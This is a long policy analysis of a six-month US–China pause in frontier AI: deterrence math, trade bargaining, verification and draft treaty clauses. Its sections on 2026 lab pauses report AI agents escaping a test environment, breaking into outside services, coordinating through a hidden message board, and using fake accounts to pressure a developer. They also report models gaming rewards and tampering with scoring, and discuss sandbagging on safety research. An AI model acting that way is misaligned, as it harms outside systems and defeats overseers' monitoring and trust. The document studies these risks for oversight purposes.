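
response window = catch-up time − time needed to restart

The main example assumes the leader can restart at once. A secret program that began on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. One that began two years later would need only 5.74 months, because the follower would have many more chips by then. An observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change.

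### What deterrence costs

Gan next asks whether both countries would choose to comply. The payoffs are invented. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two would split evenly in a race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

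| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country cheats and gets away with it (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while the other cheats (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a pause to a race, but each would do better still by cheating. Without monitoring, both race.

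Suppose monitoring turns up evidence of cheating m times a month on average. The chance that a cheat escapes detection throughout a window of w months is then e^(−mw). A country that catches its rival will restart, since racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6, so the cheat ends up with R. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a secret advance:

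m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w

Halving the response window therefore doubles the monitoring required.

Each country pays 27 × m for monitoring, another invented figure. Neither will pay more than it gains from pausing instead of racing, which is C − R, or 1.5. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The agreement can last as long as the follower's catch-up time is longer than this window, which is until month 18.9. The payoff from racing is 1.0, so the values in the last column of the table have to stay above 1.0 for the agreement to last.

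| Month in which the secret program starts | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of pausing after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the price of monitoring, and also on how quickly the leader can restart. At half the price, cooperation holds to month 31.8, after which the 36-month pause would end before a cheating side could catch up. At double the price, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

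The two countries could also extend the agreement by committing to the same amount of safety research and verifying it. Gan illustrates this by lowering the assumed risk of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%. Matched safety research reduced risk by the same proportion in a simulated 36-month pause. With the lower risk, pausing would be worth more, cheating would be less tempting, and cooperation would hold to month 25.5.

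Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 32% chance of being caught in time and a 68% chance of success. It would comply only because cheating is no better for it than the pause. Many governments would want more protection. To cut the chance of success to 10% on the first day, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

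### What this means for six months

A six-month pause could hold because it would end long before month 18.9 and, more importantly, before a cheating follower could catch up. A follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to do so, and the leader would restart after six in any case. The fixed end date would therefore protect the leader more than inspectors would, and the United States would come out ahead even if inspectors missed the cheating.

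Solving Gan's equations for this case shows that the follower would still close about 60% of the gap in six months of undetected cheating. That would be a serious loss for the leader, though a smaller one than being overtaken.

The risk grows if the parties renew the pause. One renewal would extend it to 12 months, just long enough for a follower that had cheated since the first day to catch up. The two governments would therefore need better monitoring when they renewed than when they first signed.

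Gan's simulations also suggest that a short pause can make the world safer even if only one country pauses. In the scenario, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause cuts that to 27% if both countries pause and to 29% if only the leader does. But a leader that paused alone would have used up its whole lead by the end of the pause. These figures generously assume that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other.

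### If China is closer than the model assumes

In Gan's main example, the follower depends very heavily on copying. Its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow under Gan's square-root rule. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Under the same rule, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would do research at a third of the leader's pace.

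Gan also tested stronger followers, all of them six months behind:

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time on the first day (months) | Cooperation holds to month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | none | 6.0 | never starts |
| 100% | none | 4.4 | never starts |

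If China's own research runs at a third of the American pace, cooperation would hold until somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8, which leaves much less margin than the headline result. A six-month pause would still end before China could catch up.

In Gan's model, a follower with about half the leader's compute could catch up in six months without copying anything, and at that point the fixed end date stops protecting the leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. By Gan's formula, it would have to start within about the first two months to finish before the pause ended, and inspectors would still be setting up during that time.

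If the two countries also had equally capable models, any secret advance would immediately put the country that cheated ahead. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation never starts if six months' progress is enough, but it holds until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months' progress.

### What the model leaves out

The finding that the window for cooperation shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, which depend heavily on the payoffs. Gan says that no evidence guides some of those payoffs. One test replaces the invented risks with those of the scenario, in which a race is 80% likely to end in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not believable until month 6.1, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, pausing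 is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once.

Gan also assumes that a country suffers as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main calibration, a follower that cheated for the full 36 months could pass the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack or coercion.

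Findings in the model are always true and public. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a government might restart development because of one.

Gan's cost of monitoring includes only resources. It leaves out the risk that inspections expose secrets a rival can exploit, which Coe and Vaynman treat as the central problem of arms control. If this exposure doubled the cost of monitoring for either country, the agreement in Gan's main example would never start. This favors narrow inspections that check for large training runs without reading research code.

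Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but the two governments could limit it. If they left newly installed chips switched off, the time the follower needs to catch up would stop falling.

### Open exit and secret defection

The R Street Institute cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of secret defection. Immediately after signing it, the Soviet Union began to build one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, and the countries that complied did not expect it. As an example of open exit, the institute cites Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaty system in 1934. By then the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer observed.

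Neither case fits a six-month pause very well. The convention had no inspectors, so it is good evidence against relying on promises but weak evidence about agreements that include checks. The naval planners had more than a decade to adapt to the limits, while AI companies would have only months.

The institute also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that a research program obeying a treaty would look the same as one breaking it. This is largely true of small experiments, but much less true of chips, which inspectors can count, and of very large training runs.

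The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains instead that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop other parties from enforcing them. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep serious AI safety commitments as low. A country can obstruct enforcement without any secret program, by delaying visas for inspectors, disputing which rooms they may enter and asking for another meeting. A short pause is especially vulnerable to such delays, because a few weeks of argument would use up much of its term. The obvious remedy is to hand over benefits in instalments, as the six powers did with Iran.

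Chinese analysts have the same worry about American companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) warns that companies could announce a slowdown but continue working on their models internally. It adds that eight American technology firms agreed in May to deploy their AI on classified military networks, which outsiders cannot see into.

### Threatening China with trade restrictions

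Simon Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept permanent second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or tighter limits on what China can buy. In Gan's terms, the threat makes racing less valuable to China, so pausing looks better by comparison. Fewer chips would also slow China's research and lengthen the response window.

Washington could offer to relax the chip rule it announced just before the Shenzhen summit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center abroad needs a license for its advanced American chips if it provides significant computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is based in the United States. The Treasury and the National Security Council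 wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so he could make the offer himself.

The threat would be strongest over the next year or two. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would give the US 12 times as much compute as China in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 the advantage could be from five to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself.

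But China can retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes Washington trying to secure Chinese critical minerals and magnets and to end a Chinese boycott of American soybeans. It also warns that Washington's repeated 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the administration was holding back new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the trade truce.

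Washington was bolder in November 2026, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to either strict controls or open trade.

A threat would also confirm the Chinese suspicion that pacing is a form of containment. Offering to ease existing restrictions in return for a pause would probably work better than threatening new ones. The offer would use the same leverage, and Beijing could present it at home as a gain.

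### What each side could offer

Mark Beall met Chinese Communist Party advisers, AI lab directors and security strategists in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he reports that they complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power abroad, and then about the American blacklist of Chinese companies. Beijing is likely to open by asking for relief from these restrictions.

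Export controls used to be hard to bargain over because they followed detailed published rules. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the second Trump administration has replaced much of that system with deal-making. This makes it easier to trade access to chips for a pause, though Beijing may doubt that any US concession will last.

The United States has already given up some of its leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that when Trump allowed chip sales to China in December 2025, he seemed to get nothing in return. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan complained, "We are literally handing away our advantage."

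Carnegie also doubted that the US could get much from Beijing by offering American chips, because Beijing has signaled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips only fill the gaps. Chinese companies seem keener on American chips than their government is. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that they had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. It suggests tying the quality of exported chips to the best China can make, so that the American advantage stays constant.

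If the US let China have more chips in exchange for a pause, the chips would speed up China's own research, which would shorten the response window and make the pause harder to police. Renting out chips in American-run data centers avoids much of this problem, because the operator can see roughly how customers use them.

| Possible offer | From | Could the giver take it back? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
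| Licenses to buy advanced chips | United States | Only for chips not yet delivered | Speeds up China's own research |
| Rented computing power in American-run data centers | United States | Yes, quickly | Leaves China dependent on American goodwill |
| Access to older American models | United States | Yes, if the weights stay in the United States | China's own models may be nearly as good |
| Removing companies from the blacklist | United States | Yes, by listing them again | Congress would probably object |
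| Steady exports of critical minerals | China | Yes, quickly | Only restores earlier trade |
| An end to copying American models | China | Yes, and possibly in secret | Very hard to verify |

The idea of sharing older models comes from a scenario by Scher and Thiergart. In it, an American company has built AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments agree on inspections, which fall mostly on the United States because it has most of the chips. China may also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. The case is extreme, but it shows that China would gain from any pause because the country in the lead would stop and Chinese inspectors would be there to confirm it.

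Washington would benefit a lot from an end to copying. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. American companies could get part of this benefit without China's help by improving their security.

### Whether Beijing would accept a freeze from behind

A six-month pause would hold China in second place only temporarily, and China would start and finish it about as far behind as it would have been anyway. But Beijing may expect each pause to lead to another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that it is still unclear under what conditions limits should be relaxed, and a freeze with no agreed end could easily look permanent. When Beall told a Chinese counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination,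 the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Chips are a bigger obstacle than models. Parrack argues that America's main advantage is a lead of several years in compute, while its lead in research is only a few months. A halt to training would leave the compute lead intact, which should reassure Americans who fear losing the race but also means Beijing has less to gain. If Washington kept tightening export controls during the pause, China would end it further behind in chips than it started. Beijing would therefore probably ask for at least a promise of no new controls until the pause ended.

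Gan's model shows why some compensation might be in the American interest. If the United States would win 55% of strategic control in a race instead of 50%, China has less to gain from a pause, and cooperation ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. By the same formulas, cooperation in the 55% case would again last until about month 19 if the United States offered China a benefit worth 0.2, less than a tenth of what the pause is worth to China, delivered only if China complied to the end. The units are invented, but a stronger leader would generally have to offer more to keep the follower in the pause.

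The parties could also let China keep developing until it reached the American level. *AI Breakout Time* (2026) mentions this kind of freeze, in which companies that are behind may catch up but nobody may go further. It would answer the complaint about second place, but it would also remove most of the American response window. Inspectors would have to measure how capable each new Chinese model was instead of only confirming that training had stopped. Congress would be very unlikely to accept it.

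The most plausible bargain looks like an equal halt with a fixed end, no new export controls during it, and some rented computing power released month by month. Each government would give up something it could take back within weeks. Whether that is enough for Beijing depends on how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger of losing control of AI. If they saw little danger, they would have no strong reason to stop while China was behind.

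## What a few months could find out

Neither government has good evidence on how dangerous the newest AI systems are, because the companies that build them hold most of it. A first-phase pause would give both governments a chance to collect some. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their own work in 2026, and what they learned in a few weeks is the best available guide to what the governments could learn from a joint pause.

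### Two proposals from 2023

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training so that AI companies and outside experts could write shared safety protocols. The companies kept training, so nobody learned whether six months would have been enough to write them.

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports his argument that models then could not act as coherent agents, so studying their risks felt like learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point, because researchers can study only existing models during a pause, and nobody in 2023 had a model that could break into another company's computers by itself.

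*Coordinated pausing*, published by Alaga and Schuett in September 2023, proposed starting a pause when a model failed a safety test. The developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, and would stop publishing related research. Other developers would be warned and do the same. They would all resume once the dangerous ability had been analyzed and safeguards were in place. Alaga and Schuett did not say what should count as failing, which they considered one of the hardest parts. They also worried that competitors who agreed to stop together might break antitrust law.

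Instead, each company wrote a safety policy with its own thresholds. In August 2026 Anthropic was still calling for a way to coordinate. But the warning step happened informally that summer. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched its own records and found three intrusions by its models.

### OpenAI's two weeks

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in research. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

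Engineers then went through the research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had cooperated for months before the intrusion, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know existed. The company had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. This takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. If the monitoring system flags a serious violation and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they have to stop the run.

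OpenAI also spent the time testing Astra, an unreleased model. On August 7 it decided that Astra might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra also used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack nearby systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

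A company with full access to its own model therefore needed about three and a half weeks to confirm one dangerous ability.

### Anthropic's pauses and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's most productive pause came before the July incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that by spring the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks models train on, faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. Staff found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Some rewarded cheating, and others were broken or misconfigured.

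After the July incidents, Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks and also paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, with new software to monitor for escape attempts. The company also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as serious. This finding points to a cause that other developers could look for in their own training.

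On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It is too early to know what Anthropic will learn from the delay.

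Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei has proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, and six such waits add up to only 84 days. He is right that this would hardly slow anything, especially since Anthropic can keep using its older models for the same research. But if the company measured the pace of its research during each wait and again afterward, it would learn how much the newest model contributes.

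### Questions for a joint pause

During a joint pause, the two governments could work on questions that no company can answer alone. The judgments in the last column are rough.

| Question | What the two sides could do | What six months could settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance** | | |
| Do declared chips match outside estimates? | Compare declarations with sales records, satellite images and random counts | Most of it for large sites, little for hidden ones |
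| Do trial inspections work? | Have inspectors search for violations that the host has staged | A rough detection rate |
| **Models** | | |
| How dangerous are the strongest unreleased models? | Test them on the owner's machines | Specific abilities, but not whether a model is safe |
| Do the two sides' tests agree? | Run the same tests on the same models | Whether the scores match, but perhaps not why |
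| **Research** | | |
| How much does AI speed up AI development? | Compare researchers who have AI help with others who don't | Today's effect, but not the next model's |

### Checking declarations and inspectors

Comparing declarations with outside estimates is the easiest of these jobs. If China declared 900,000 AI chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 million, American officials would not know at first whether it had hidden the other 200,000 or whether the estimate was wrong. Customs records and random visits could narrow the gap within a few months. A perfect match would not prove that the declaration was complete, because a government could declare only the chips it knew its rival had found. Each side should therefore keep its estimate secret until it has the other's declaration.

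To judge inspections, the parties need to know how often inspectors miss violations. The host could stage some, for example by hiding chips or starting a short training job without telling the inspectors when. If the inspectors caught all 20 staged violations, the parties could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of similar ones. A government that was really cheating would hide its violations better, but negotiators would still have a figure to argue about, as the experts of 1958 did for their seismic stations.

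Inspectors might miss intrusions if they see only the records a company selects. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three intrusions but missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it had chosen the wrong records. Staff found the fourth only while assembling records to give to METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Anthropic's own model reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Inspectors would need access to all of a lab's records, and AI can evidently search on that scale.

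METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is probably the closest thing so far to a trial inspection. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, including about 15 interviews. It covered one question at one willing company. A six-month pause would leave time for about two such studies in a row, and Chinese inspectors at an American company could expect less cooperation than METR did.

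### Testing the strongest models

Astra's case suggests that testers can confirm a specific dangerous ability in weeks. Showing that a model is safe is much harder. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their only evidence was the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

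This kind of reassurance will weaken as models improve. Six months of testing could not replace it, because researchers still can't reliably tell whether a model generally behaves well or does so only when it notices it is being tested.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have already disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. In separate investigations published in October, both found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. AISI had given Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious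 Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code.

American and Chinese testers could probably agree on scores within a few months, but they might disagree for years about what the scores mean. They could start with an open-weight model that each side can run itself, since any difference in results would then come from their methods. They could then run the agreed tests on unreleased models.

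### How much AI speeds up AI development

The best estimate so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

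The range affects how much progress a pause would hold back. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, six months without frontier development would hold back as much progress as used to take about 11 months. At 1.1 times, it would hold back less than seven months' worth, and at 2.9 times, more than 17.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, which is probably not quite true, stopping automated AI research alone would cut the pace from 1.9 times the earlier pace to about 1.2 times. That would be a large slowdown from a rule that stopped no training runs, though such a rule is much harder to check.

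Companies' own accounts are not a good substitute for outside measurement. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size and wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

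During a pause, companies could collect better evidence than surveys provide. They could give similar groups of researchers the same tasks and let only some of the groups use AI. The tasks could be problems that colleagues had already solved, so that the experiment would not advance the frontier. A few months should be enough to measure the effect of today's models, but not how much the next generation would add, because nobody would be building it.

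### How much safety research AI could do

Many hopes for a pause depend on AI systems doing much of the safety research. OpenAI already expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. These hopes assume that the models will do the work as well as they can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could, among the ways a misaligned model might cause catastrophic harm.

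Even mild sandbagging could waste much of a short pause. If a model secretly did only two-thirds of the safety work it was capable of, six months would produce four months' worth of results. A model might also produce research that looks better than it is. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks would tamper with its own scoring. That was an extreme case, but people would still have to check important results themselves, which would limit how much they could get done in a few months. The need for checking would also limit what Amodei's extra year or two of safety research could produce.

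During a pause, researchers could test whether a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on safety research. They could give it pairs of similar tasks, describe one task in each pair as safety research, and see whether it did worse on those. If it did, they could compare saved versions from different stages of its training to find when the behavior began, without training a new model. Anthropic has already used a saved version for a related purpose. In February, it noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to cheat for rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved version that had not yet learned to cheat.

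Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that solving alignment well enough to make the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate.

### Whether shared results would help a rival

Test results can also help the people who receive them build stronger models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. A company that won't publish such evidence is unlikely to share it with a Chinese delegation.

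Some results reveal much more than others. If Chinese officials learned that Astra could break into a well-protected browser, they would know that such a model was possible, though not how to train one. The two previously unknown flaws it found are more sensitive, because anyone who learned of them could exploit them until the software's makers fixed them. Training methods are the most valuable secret, and testers do not need them to measure what a model can do.

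Safety findings can also help a competitor. When Anthropic repaired its faulty practice tasks, it probably made its models more capable as well as safer, since a model learns little that is useful from a broken task. Both governments might reasonably share such findings anyway, because an AI system that escaped in one country could do damage in the other.

The two sides could exchange only conclusions, such as whether a model was above or below an agreed threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions freely even though it had to withhold most of the evidence. But a conclusion that only says whether a threshold was reached can mislead, as "not yet by a factor of 2" did when one indicator was at 1.97. A range would be more informative and reveal little more.

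A rival would also have no reason to believe a finding it could not check, so testers from both countries would have to watch the tests on the owner's machines and take away only the agreed result. American companies would still reveal more than Chinese ones, but much less than under whole-lab inspection, because the testers would see how a model behaved but not how the company had built it.

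## What a six-month agreement might say and the legal powers it would need

Neither government has published a draft of a first-phase pause. The table below illustrates what a 180-day agreement could contain, with a modest and a stronger version of each clause. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and the numbers are only starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | Modest version | Stronger version |
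|---|---|---|
| Scope | No company based in either country trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | Also no post-training of frontier models, no new frontier releases, and at most 15% of each company's computing power for research that makes models more capable |
| Start date | 30 days after signature | The same, but companies may not use any frontier model they finish after signature |
| Declarations | Every data center above 10 MW, and every site a frontier company uses | Every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and a monthly account of what each frontier company used its chips for |
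| Visits | Ten for each side, at a week's notice, to count chips and read job records | Resident inspectors at the largest sites, and visits elsewhere at a day's notice |
| Incident notices | Within seven days, when an AI agent breaks into systems in the other country | Within 72 hours, when an agent escapes its developer's control anywhere |
| Permitted safety work | Anything below the training limit | Only work on an agreed list, with tests of the model before and after |
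| What each side receives | No new American chip controls and no new Chinese limits on mineral exports | The same, plus rented computing power for Chinese companies, released monthly |
| Expiry | Ends on day 180 unless both governments renew it in writing | The same, plus 30 days' notice before either side leaves early |

The start date needs care because a month's warning would encourage companies to rush their training runs, as the nuclear powers rushed their tests in 1958. The stronger version would remove most of the reward for rushing, since a company could not use the new model until the pause ended.

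The deadline for incident notices should run from the moment a government learns of an incident, since companies usually know first.

In deciding which safety work to permit, the drafters could borrow from *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026). Westover and Sheffield want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabeling their work. They would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than let useful capabilities work through, and they would mostly ignore activities that take very little computing power. A list of permitted projects would also err on the side of restriction, because any project not on it would have to wait.

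### What counts as stopping

Most disputes would probably be about the scope clause. The simplest rule is a limit on training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such limits appealed to regulators because larger pre-training runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and because the size of a run roughly predicted how capable the model would be.

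The size of a pre-training run has become a poorer guide to how capable a model will be. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. A ban on new pre-training runs would have stopped none of that. The limit therefore has to include post-training and add up all the training that goes into the same set of weights, or copies of them, during the pause. Otherwise a company could stop just below the limit, save the model and call the next stage a new run.

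A pause with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have let Anthropic carry on almost as before. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models") quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. These include models that advanced the frontier. The limit does look sufficient if the main worry is a hidden data center, since satellites can probably find a site big enough to exceed it in six months.

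A limit of 10^25 FLOP is safer, though it might still allow some of those models. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models above the same limit. A declared site with 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, which gives inspectors time to notice. A hidden site small enough to avoid detection by satellite could also reach that total during the pause, but its operators would need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's to produce a frontier model.

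A freeze on releases is the easiest rule to check, because anyone can see a new product, but it would let companies keep developing stronger models in private. 机器之心 found three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts, dated August, September and November 2026, and the last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A release freeze that began in July would have permitted all three. Such a freeze would at least keep Chinese developers from copying new American models. But IFP warns that a widening gap between a company's private models and everyone else's could give that company economic power or an advantage in cyber operations.

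Governments could instead ban automated AI research, the practice that worried the employees who signed the July letter. Such a ban would be hard to define because researchers now use AI for much of their ordinary coding. IFP proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and moving resources from those to safety work or to serving customers. It accepts that AI might still improve much faster under this rule than it does today, so the proposal is a form of pacing rather than a pause.

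Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power, in addition to requiring the audited disclosures that Lifland wants. The cap would apply regardless of who or what does the research. In their example, a company starts at 64%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan's model assumes, cutting that share to 15% would slow research to about 48% of its earlier pace. Six months under the cap would then delay progress by roughly three months. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, which they would use to set up something more durable.

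### Perplexity as a limit

The remaining option is to limit capability itself. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its score on a text of N tokens is

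log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. Researchers also call this number the loss. Lower is better: a perfect predictor would score 0, and one that always hesitated between two equally likely tokens would score 0.69.

Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as replacing today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

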